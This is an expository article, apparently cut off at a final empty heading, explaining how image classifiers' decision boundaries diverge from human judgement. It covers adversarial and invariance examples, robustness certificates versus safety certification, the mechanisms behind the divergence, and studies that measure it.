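# Differences between deep networks' decision boundaries and human judgement, and the certification of safety-critical systems

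## What does it mean for a network's decision boundary to differ from human judgement?

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which engineers tune by running the program on examples. When people have given the examples labels such as "pedestrian" or "malignant", the tuned network can apply such labels to unlabelled inputs. Engineers use these networks in partly self-driving cars and in medical diagnosis, where a wrong label can injure someone.

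A network that classifies inputs divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the edges between the regions form its decision boundary. People also divide these inputs, though less explicitly, and their divisions don't quite match the network's. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) attributes the unsafe errors of deep networks to this mismatch.

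### Scores, labels and the boundary

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one score for each class. The input is a list of numbers, such as the 784 brightness values, each between 0 and 1, that make up a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image. With m classes, the scores are f₁(x) to f_m(x), and the network labels x with the highest-scoring class, written arg max_j f_j(x).

If a network classifies a traffic light as "stop" or "go" from two measurements, such as hue and brightness, each input is a point on a plane. We can colour a point red if its "stop" score is higher and green if its "go" score is higher. The decision boundary is the line where the colours meet. The two scores are equal on this line, and a small step across it changes the label. For real photographs, the space has thousands or millions of dimensions and the boundary is a crumpled surface, but it is defined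 in the same way.

A network's decision boundary separates inputs to which it gives different labels. Where this boundary differs from the one a person would draw, the network and the person label the inputs between the two boundaries differently, and the network is wrong on those inputs by human standards. An ordinary accuracy test checks a few thousand inputs and counts the disagreements. It gives no direct information about the inputs in between.

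### The human oracle

The second sheet is a fiction, of course. Nobody could label every possible arrangement of 784 pixels. Researchers write it down as a function anyway and call it the human oracle: an idealised function that returns the label a competent person would give to any input. Huang and colleagues write the oracle as H and give it the same form as the network, with a score for each class. An erroneous behaviour of the network is then any legitimate input x for which

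arg max_j f_j(x) ≠ arg max_j H_j(x),

that is, any input where the network's top label differs from the oracle's. For a medical scan, they take the medical expert as the oracle. They set aside the slips that human labellers make, counting those as part of the error that no classifier could remove. So the oracle is a standard of judgement, and real people only approximate it.

Sometimes a competent person would decline to label an input. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give their oracle an extra "garbage class" for inputs that have no proper label, such as a scribble in a digit-recognition task. Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020), in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, use the label 0 when the human cannot decide. A scribble that is clearly not a digit differs from a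 digit that might be a 3 or a 5, but in both cases the oracle can return "cannot tell" instead of guessing.

### Distance and the norm ball

Much of the research on these errors starts from an input that the network gets right and then changes it slightly. "Slightly" needs a measure, and the usual one is the L_p distance:

‖x′ − x‖_p = (Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

Suppose a change adds 0.1 to one pixel and 0.2 to another, and leaves the rest alone. Its L₁ distance is the sum of the changes, 0.3. Its L₂ distance is the straight-line distance, about 0.22. Its L_∞ distance is the largest single change, 0.2, and its L₀ distance is the number of altered pixels, 2. The norm ball of radius d around an input x is the set of all inputs whose distance from x is at most d. In two dimensions, an L₂ ball is a disc and an L_∞ ball is a square.

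Huang and colleagues use these pieces to define an adversarial example. Given an input x on which the network and the human agree, an adversarial example is another input x′ inside the norm ball around x that the human labels the same as x but the network labels differently. They keep the name only for historical reasons and say that the mismatch need not involve an attacker. Their illustrations include a traffic light that a network misreads after one pixel changes, a medical record whose label flips from "positive" to "negative" because of two misspelt words, and a driving controller that turns left instead of right when rain is added to the image. The norm ball is a convenient but rough substitute for human judgement, because rain alters many pixels at once and so may put the image far outside any small ball, even though no driver would steer differently because of it.

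### Nine combinations

An adversarial example is only one way the two boundaries can differ. Xu and colleagues list the others by allowing both the human and the network to be unsure. The network counts as unsure, and gets the label 0, when its two highest scores are within a chosen threshold ε of each other. If the human and the network agree on an input x and neither is unsure, each can then be unsure about a nearby input x′, keep the old label or switch to a new one.

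| | Human unsure | Human keeps old label | Human gives new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network unsure** | no error | uncertainty example | uncertainty example |
| **Network keeps old label** | adversarial example | no error | invariance example |
| **Network gives new label** | adversarial example | adversarial example | no error |

An invariance example (Xu and colleagues write "invariant example") is the reverse of an adversarial example, because the input changes in a way that matters to people but the network's label stays the same. Xu and colleagues take the idea from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 pixels change, though overly invariant networks still label it 3. Xu and colleagues themselves added the uncertainty example,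 for which the human has a clear answer but the network does not.

Two of the table's cells are somewhat questionable. The left-hand column counts a case as adversarial whenever the network is confident and the human cannot tell. The survey's definition is narrower because it requires the human to keep the old label. It is also more useful, since it picks out cases with a right answer. The bottom right-hand cell rules out an error only when there are two classes. With three, a person might see a red light turn green while the network's label changes from red to amber. The table records no error because both labels are new, but the survey's definition counts one because the labels differ. Xu and colleagues do say, more cautiously, that "no obvious error" follows from the diagonal cells.

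### A worked example on one number

Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1. A human labels it "stop" below 0.45 and "go" above 0.55, and is unsure in between. The network labels it "stop" below 0.58 and "go" above 0.62, with its own unsure band in between. (This band would appear if, for example, the network's two scores cross at 0.60, the gap between them grows by 0.1 for every 0.01 the input moves away from 0.60, and ε is 0.2.) The network's boundary is therefore a little too high.

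| Input | Human | Network | Starting from 0.70 | Starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | stop | stop | no error | no error |
| 0.50 | unsure | stop | adversarial (wide sense) | adversarial (wide sense) |
| 0.57 | go | stop | adversarial | invariance |
| 0.60 | go | unsure | uncertainty | uncertainty |
| 0.65 | go | go | no error | no error |

At 0.70 the human and the network both choose the label "go". At 0.57 the human still chooses "go" but the network has switched to "stop", so 0.57 is an adversarial example when the starting point is 0.70. At 0.60 the human has no doubt but the network's scores for the two labels are nearly equal, which makes 0.60 an uncertainty example. At 0.30 both choose "stop". Moving from 0.30 up to 0.57 changes the human's label to "go" but leaves the network's at "stop", so 0.57 is an invariance example when the starting point is 0.30.

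The point 0.57 is the same whether it is reached from 0.70 or from 0.30. The human labels it "go" and the network labels it "stop", and that disagreement is enough to count as an error under the survey's definition. "Adversarial" and "invariance" describe how the disagreement is reached. A single misplaced boundary can therefore make a network both too sensitive and too insensitive. Moving down from 0.70, the network's label holds for only 0.08, while the human's would hold for 0.15. Moving up from 0.30, the human begins to doubt after 0.15, while the network's label holds for 0.28.

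### Being unsure when control changes hands

Xu and colleagues argue that an unsure network can cause harm even though it can ask for help. Their example is a car that does most of the driving and hands control back to a person only when necessary. If the network is confident and wrong, the car acts when it should have done something else or handed over. If the network is unsure about a scene that any driver would find easy, the car tries to hand over when the driver, seeing no difficulty, has stopped paying attention.

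They also searched for such inputs with a program that alters an image inside a norm ball to make the network's scores as close to equal as it can. On images of digits and of everyday objects, it found altered pictures that they judged a person would still label easily. In one search, changes of at most 0.1 per pixel were enough to make all the scores equal. A tie between all the classes is an extreme case. A digit network that gives 3 and 5 equally high scores already counts as unsure in the table, and such two-way ties should be much easier to come across than a tie between all ten digits.

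The same problem has since arisen in driverless taxis, with a remote worker in place of the driver. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025 and left traffic signals dark. The company designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may still ask a person to confirm. According to the copy of the statement in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests piled up faster than people could answer them. The delays worsened the existing congestion.

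A person who does answer may also be wrong. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. The case fits Xu and colleagues' table only loosely, because a car's software contains much besides a classifier. But the human oracle would have answered "yes", and neither the remote worker nor the surrounding traffic behaved like the oracle.

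### Certification and robustness certificates

Regulators and mathematicians both speak of "certified" systems, and they mean different things by it.

*Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the European Union's main aviation safety law, defines certification as recognition, after an appropriate assessment, that a product or person complies with the applicable requirements. A new aircraft design earns its type certificate when the manufacturer has shown that it meets an agreed set of requirements, the "certification basis", and has no feature that makes it unsafe to operate. *Aircraft certification*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes four steps. First, the manufacturer presents the design, and the requirements in force become the starting point. Second, the manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance with each requirement. Third, it shows compliance through analysis,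 simulation and tests that include bird strikes. Finally, the agency issues the certificate if it is satisfied. The standard period for a large aircraft is five years.

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a network's label does not change anywhere in a stated region around an input, usually a norm ball. It involves no authority or intended use, and it does not establish that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, so a wrongly labelled input can have one too. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which has a certificate everywhere but poor accuracy. In the worked example, one can validly prove that no change of up to 0.005 from 0.57 alters the network's "stop", even though that label is wrong. At 0.30,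 one can prove that "stop" holds for every change of up to 0.27, a range that includes 0.57.

Tramèr and colleagues produced this effect in a real network for reading digits. For 87% of test images, the network was guaranteed to keep the original image's correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The researchers then made changes within that limit that altered the digit a person would read. On the images they made by hand, the network agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time, about the same as guessing, even though the guarantee still held. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere, since it has to change its label somewhere to tell classes apart.

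Huang and colleagues use "certification" in the regulator's sense, for a process in which a manufacturer demonstrates to an authority that a product behaves correctly before the product goes into use. They call robustness to small changes an important "low-level requirement" within this process. It seems right, then, to treat a robustness certificate as one item of evidence that an applicant might submit.

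Their worry about safety-critical use follows from their examples of misread lights and misdiagnosed patients. They write that such errors are "essentially caused by the inconsistency of the decision boundaries" of trained networks and human oracles. This is close to true by definition, because they define an error as a difference between the network's label and the oracle's. The mismatch also gives them "significant concerns" about whether anyone can safely use deep learning where a failure could kill people. The mismatch alone does not settle that question, because even a wide region of disagreement may do no harm if a car never meets the inputs in it. The danger also depends on what those inputs are, so a very narrow region could be deadly if it contains school buses.

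## Why do networks trained on human labels draw different boundaries?

Huang and colleagues' survey blames unsafe errors on inconsistencies between a network's decision boundaries and human judgement, which comes close to restating the errors. A better explanation would identify something in the data or the training that moves the boundary away from where people would draw it, and that an engineer can alter to see whether the boundary moves back. The survey goes straight from its claim to the properties that engineers might verify, so the mechanisms have to come from other work.

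### Many boundaries fit the same labels

Training adjusts a network until its labels match the ones people gave the training examples, but it barely constrains how the network labels inputs far from any example. In the one-number traffic light of the previous section, the human switches from "stop" to "go" at around 0.50 and the network at around 0.60. Suppose the training examples include a "stop" at 0.30 and a "go" at 0.70, with nothing in between. Both boundaries fit every example, as does any other boundary between 0.30 and 0.70. They would also get the same score on a test set with the same gap.

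D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

To see how much it matters, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection. They tested all the copies on ObjectNet, which shows some of the same kinds of object in varied settings and positions.

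| | ResNet-50 | Larger pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Disagreement between two copies, ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Same, only classes shared with ObjectNet | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Disagreement between two copies, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Part of the rise in disagreement from ImageNet to ObjectNet follows from the networks' lower accuracy. Two networks that are each right on 76% of images can disagree on at most 48% of them, while two that are each right on 26% can disagree on many more. The results on damaged images are better evidence of differences between the networks. The standard deviation in accuracy across the ResNet-50 copies was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not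 predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in medicine. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in their random starting values, performed alike on photographs from the camera types used in training. Their accuracy varied more on a camera type that was not in the training data. The evidence from skin photographs was weaker. Accuracy on one skin type varied between otherwise identical networks by more than chance would easily explain, but the researchers call this result exploratory.

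Increasing network size weakens this mechanism but doesn't remove it. The larger networks disagreed roughly half as often on ObjectNet, but still on a quarter of the images. D'Amour and colleagues suspect that underspecification may account for a larger share of the remaining errors as networks grow.

### Predictive cues that people do not use

Retrained networks often err in the same direction, whereas their errors would scatter if chance alone placed the boundary. This happens because the training data contain a cue that predicts the label but isn't what people mean by it. Researchers call reliance on such a cue shortcut learning. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicts the label in the training set, but it would be missing in a clinic where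 doctors use the network before judging the lesion themselves.

The best-known shortcut is texture. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed each image to people for 0.3 seconds and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan images with small filters. The people and the networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks at most 43% of the time.

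Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly selected painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%. It was also more robust than the ordinary network to almost every kind of image distortion they tried, except blurring. The architecture had not changed, so the original preference for texture must have come largely from the data.

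They also plausibly suggest that ordinary training favours texture because texture is often enough to identify the object. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of a cat, still had the correct label among its top five guesses, out of 1,000 possible labels, for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures.

Researchers have recently disputed the size of this bias towards texture and whether it exists. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the texture in the mixed images covers the whole picture, which makes networks favour it, and that people answered by clicking on icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Its alternative test damages one cue at a time in normal photographs and measures how far accuracy falls. Damaging shape reduced accuracy more than damaging texture.

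That comparison is only fair if both kinds of damage are equally severe. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to equalise them by measuring how much each reduces the statistical differences between 16 categories of image, then comparing accuracy at equal reductions. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which disturbs shape. The comparison is still imperfect, because blurring also cut one of their two measures of shape to 57% of its original value. But with this adjustment, the 2025 result no longer holds for the distortions they used.

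Tests that use mixed images also have problems. When Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the cues in images from each benchmark, agreement on the original set was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also point out that the usual score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A rising score may therefore mean only that the network has got worse at recognising textures.

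The 2018 finding seems reliable about which cue CNNs use when the two conflict. It is less certain how much they need texture to recognise an ordinary photograph, although the 2026 evidence again favours texture. Newer designs may depend less on either cue. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them to one another, generally kept more of their accuracy than CNNs under both kinds of damage.

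### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also use patterns that, unlike texture, people can't see, and that adversarial examples work by changing these patterns.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so its sign tends to match the class. It is robust if this average stays positive even after the worst permitted small change to each input. Suppose a feature equals +0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs. It is robust if a small change to the image can shift it by at most 0.1. If the shift can reach 0.8, the feature is useful but non-robust, because it predicts the class of unaltered images but a small change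 to the pixels can reverse its sign.

Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, say of a dog, and picked a different target class, say "frog". They changed the pixels very slightly until an already trained network labelled the image "frog", then stored the altered image with that label. A person would still see a dog, and would think every image in the collection had the wrong label. The researchers then trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels. They did this for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and for a reduced version of ImageNet.

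| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row, where targets are fixed, every training image of a dog is labelled "frog", so a network that learned what dogs look like would label normal dogs "frog" and get them all wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned the invisible frog pattern and relied on it despite the visible dog. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

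Goh (2019) replies in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the alterations may carry faint traces of visible features from the target class, and finds that with random targets these traces can explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answer in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this is why they included the fixed targets, where the visible features favour the wrong label. This seems right, so the smaller figures in the last row are better evidence than the larger ones above them.

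Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, shows that some adversarial examples are unrelated to useful features. Nakkiran searched for image changes that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. The altered images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images, the new network classified only 2.5% of normal images correctly, because it had learned to recognise the visible dog and give it the label assigned in training.

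Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed otherwise. They argue that repairing the quirks of individual networks would still leave the adversarial examples that come from useful features. Crawford and colleagues have since estimated how common each kind is by checking whether a change that fools a network also affects four retrained copies of it. On CIFAR-10, up to 40% of successful changes of at most 3/255 per pixel barely affected the copies, which suggests that those changes exploited quirks of the original network. With a limit of 8/255, only 0.2% did. So quirks matter mainly for the very smallest changes, and with a slightly higher limit nearly all successful changes seem to involve patterns that other networks share.

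Another objection is that these features may be useful only for a particular way of learning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the non-robust features with labels and with methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They scored each type of feature by its worst result across the methods, as a fraction of the result with normal images. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307.

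Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training. This doesn't contradict what Ilyas and colleagues say about networks trained on human labels, and if anything it suggests that the labels are partly responsible. A network trained only to get the label right can use any pattern that predicts it. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a version of this: small two-layer networks given ordinary training on artificial data mainly learn the non-robust features, even though robust ones are available.

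Whether these features are mistakes depends on what the network is for. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats them as useful for prediction but unrecognisable to people, perhaps because our eyes aren't sharp enough. They might help a scientist looking for unknown patterns, but a car that has to read signs painted for human drivers is better off without them.

### Many tiny changes add up

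It may still seem odd that a change too small to see can move an input across a boundary. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If each value changes by δᵢ, the score changes by

Δs = Σ wᵢδᵢ.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose each value has a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and, on a scale from 0 to 1, can move by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. In the worst case, every value with a positive weight rises and every value with a negative weight falls. All the terms then have the same sign, and the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9. If the directions are random, most terms cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015, nearly 400 times less.

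In logistic regression, a standard linear method, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so a shift of 5.9 is enough to turn 95% confidence in "go" into 95% confidence in "stop". Camera noise is more like the random case, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. The worst-case shift is larger than the random one by a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs, so the problem gets worse with larger images.

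Deep networks aren't linear, but something similar may happen inside them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has internal units, which is possible because few features are active at once. This arrangement is called superposition. It makes the features overlap slightly, so activating one also shifts others. These shifts are normally small, but an attacker can activate many features a little so that they all shift a chosen feature in the same direction, as the pixels did in the linear sum.

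Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made small artificial networks, which squeeze 100 features into 20 units, easier to fool. Training these networks to resist attack reduced superposition. Their evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is less direct. Adversarial images activated 2.8 times as many features in its last stage as normal images did. They acknowledge that nobody can yet vary superposition in a real network to test its effect. Their small networks also reconstruct their inputs instead of labelling them. They write that the field has no widely accepted explanation of adversarial examples.

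Engineers can, however, change the training data. In adversarial training, they generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network the correct label for each. In Crawford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 94.1% of normal images correctly, but only 0.7% after an attack that changed each pixel by at most 8/255. The adversarially trained version classified 87.8% of normal images correctly and 61.6% after the same attack, but only 14.2% when the limit was raised to 16/255. Adversarial training therefore moves the boundary further from the images, but it lowers accuracy on normal images, and a somewhat larger change can still cross the boundary.

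### Changes that people notice and networks do not

The linear classifier also has the opposite fault of giving the same score to images that look completely different to people. About half of its 150,528 weights are +0.01, so shuffling the 75,000 or so image values that these weights multiply would not change the score. The values multiplied by the other half could also be shuffled among themselves. Doing both would turn a photograph of a green light into coloured static, but the classifier would still label it "go" with the same confidence.

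Real networks are more sensitive than this to the arrangement of pixels, but Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier work in which CNNs could still classify images after their overall shape had been destroyed and only texture remained. Their own network with 9-by-9 patches doesn't use information about how distant parts of an image fit together. Training does little to change this because once a few cues separate the classes in the training set, responding to more of them barely improves the result. The network can therefore still fail to respond to a change that would make a person pick another label.

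Jiang and colleagues' results with CNNs are consistent with this, since warping reduced accuracy less than blurring did at matched levels of damage. But a warped image of a dog still shows a dog, so that test can't show whether a network misses a real change of label. The handwritten 3 that Tramèr and colleagues turned into a 5 is a more direct example of such a miss.

Some attempts to prevent adversarial examples make this insensitivity worse. Jacobsen and colleagues, who called the problem excessive invariance, traced it in part to training networks to give the same label throughout a norm ball. In the one-number example, an engineer who trained the network to keep the label "stop" for every change of up to 0.28 from 0.30 would train it to give the wrong label at 0.57. Even if the training worked as intended, it would put the boundary in the wrong place. Choosing the size of the ball therefore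 requires knowing how people would label the inputs inside it, which can't be determined from the distance measure alone.

### Which part of the error each mechanism affects

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the overall error of a network N as

G = Σₓ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} × O(x).

Here f(x) is the true label, and the term in braces is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. O is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. They divide this error into an estimation error, an approximation error and a Bayes error.

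Suppose a network errs on 9% of inputs, the best network with the same architecture would err on 6%, and the best possible classifier of any kind would err on 2%. The estimation error is the 3 points that better weights could remove. The approximation error is the 4 points that only a better architecture could remove. The Bayes error is the last 2 points, which remain, for example, because people label the same image differently. Huang and colleagues say that the methods in their survey address the estimation error.

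Texture bias is mostly estimation error, since the same ResNet-50 architecture came to favour shape when Geirhos and colleagues changed its training data. The network with 9-by-9 patches, however, cannot compare distant parts of an image, whatever its weights. Even after training on the repainted photographs, it had the right label in its top five for only 10.0% of them, against 79.0% for a full ResNet-50, and much of that gap must be approximation error.

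Excessive invariance can be estimation error or approximation error, depending on whether the same architecture could detect the missed change with different weights. The same is true of sensitivity to tiny changes. Adversarial training alters only the weights, so any error it corrects was estimation error. But if Gorton and Lewis are right that networks are fragile because they pack in too many features, some of the remaining error is approximation error, which a larger network might reduce.

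Bayes error can contribute to these mechanisms, although none of them creates it. Nakkiran built a task with images that are almost entirely black or white, on a scale from −1 to +1, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple boundary would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet18 trained until it matched 99.9% of 10,000 noisy labels had to bend its boundary around the mislabelled images, and changes of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its predictions for almost every test image. Disagreement between labellers may therefore make a network fragile if the network fits it too closely, as well as limiting the best possible accuracy.

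The operational profile, O, matters as much as the three-way split. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks have almost the same error if O describes ordinary ImageNet pictures, and their differences affect the error only when O includes something like pixelated images or images from a new retinal camera. Training picks up non-robust features because they lower the error on ordinary images. Images altered in the worst possible direction have almost no probability in most profiles, so a network can lower its error by relying on patterns that no person would use. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that engineers who want robust networks will have to build human assumptions into the training explicitly.

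## How far apart are human and machine boundaries when they are measured?

Engineers who build human assumptions into a network's training will want to know whether its decision boundary has moved closer to people's. Researchers can't compare the two boundaries everywhere, so they sample them. Some gradually blend an example of one category into an example of another and record where people and networks switch labels. Others show people and networks the same difficult images and check whether they get the same ones wrong.

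### Where a duck becomes a rabbit

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, located the boundary between ducks and rabbits. They used CLIP, a network that represents text and images as lists of numbers, and mixed its numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in the proportions 1 − α and α. They then generated images from the mixtures, using five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 and six guidance scales, which set how closely the image generator follows the text. Ten images for each combination gave 300 in total.

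Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and had to choose "duck" or "rabbit". Hu and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, called a psychometric function, to each person's answers:

P(rabbit) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + e^(−β(α − α₀))).

Here α₀ is the person's boundary, the mixture at which the two answers are equally likely. β sets how steep the curve is, and λ allows for occasional slips such as pressing the wrong button. If α₀ is 0.45, β is 20 and λ is 0, the person answers "rabbit" half the time when α is 0.45 and about 73% of the time when α is 0.50. The slope at the boundary is (1 − 2λ)β/4, which is 5 here.

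The researchers gave the same images to eight classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each image, they averaged a classifier's probabilities over ImageNet's three rabbit labels and over its two duck labels, then rescaled the two averages to sum to 1. They used these as the probabilities for randomly drawing a single answer, rabbit or duck, repeated this to simulate 19 participants, and fitted the same curve. The table gives the boundary α₀ for people and three of the classifiers.

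| Guidance scale | People | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.494 | 0.400 | 0.427 | 0.362 |
| 7.5 | 0.480 | 0.419 | 0.455 | 0.418 |
| 15 | 0.485 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.464 |

People switched to "rabbit" near the middle of the range, but all eight classifiers switched earlier at every guidance scale. At a scale of 7.5, people leaned towards "duck" and ResNet-50 towards "rabbit" for mixtures between 0.419 and 0.480.

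The classifiers could tell generated ducks from generated rabbits. On 120 images made from only one of the two prompts, seven got every image right and AlexNet missed one. The number of labels doesn't explain the shift either, since adding up the probabilities instead of averaging them would have favoured rabbits even more. But ImageNet's two duck labels, "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", are rather specific, which may make a classifier less likely to label a vague, duck-like shape as a duck.

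The classifiers also generally had steeper curves, so they switched more abruptly. At a scale of 7.5, the slope was 7.92 for ResNet-50 and 6.37 for people. This result is less reliable than the shift. Most of the published slopes lie outside their own confidence intervals, which suggests a problem with the estimates. A classifier's slope also depends on its confidence scores, which an engineer can rescale without changing the top label for any image.

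Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 other people, using elephants and rabbits. The classifiers' boundaries were again mostly further from the midpoint than people's, but the differences were smaller. At the lowest guidance scale, people's boundaries were further from the midpoint than those of seven of the eight classifiers. At the highest scale, five classifiers had shallower curves than people. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on which animals and settings the researchers choose.

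The midpoint is halfway between two lists of numbers in CLIP, and an image generated from that mixture need not look exactly half duck and half rabbit, so having a boundary closer to 0.5 doesn't make people more correct. The order in which people and classifiers switch doesn't depend on where the midpoint is. But the size of the gap is measured in CLIP's units, so a difference of 0.06 may be large or small to the eye. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether the shift comes from the classifiers' training or from peculiarities of generated images.

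### Errors on the same images

A series of blended images crosses the boundary in only one area. To compare boundaries in many areas, researchers can show a person and a network the same varied set of images and compare their mistakes, because two observers with the same boundary would get the same images wrong.

Counting shared answers isn't enough, because two observers who are usually right will agree most of the time by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed a measure called error consistency, which uses a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

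κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same images, 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they agree less often.

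Suppose a person and a network each get 90 out of 100 images right. By chance, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the images. If they actually agree on 86%, then

κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

Agreement of 86%, rather than the 82% expected by chance, means that the two observers share three errors instead of one. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show that when two observers are equally accurate, κ is the same as if one had copied that fraction of its results from the other and produced the rest independently. A κ of 0.22 is thus equivalent to copying 22% of the results.

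This reading fails when the accuracies differ. Suppose that out of 100 images, the person gets 90 right and the network only 70. Even if the network's errors include all ten of the person's, it makes 20 more, so they can agree on at most 80 images. The expected agreement is 66%, so κ can't exceed (0.80 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.41. If one observer makes no errors and the other makes some, κ is always 0.

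Huang and colleagues' survey defines errors by comparing the network with an idealised human oracle, while κ compares it with real people who misread blurred or noisy pictures. A network that always matched the oracle would have a κ of 0 with every fallible person. A low κ is evidence that the network and people classify images differently, but it doesn't show that the network is less safe.

### Higher accuracy, different mistakes

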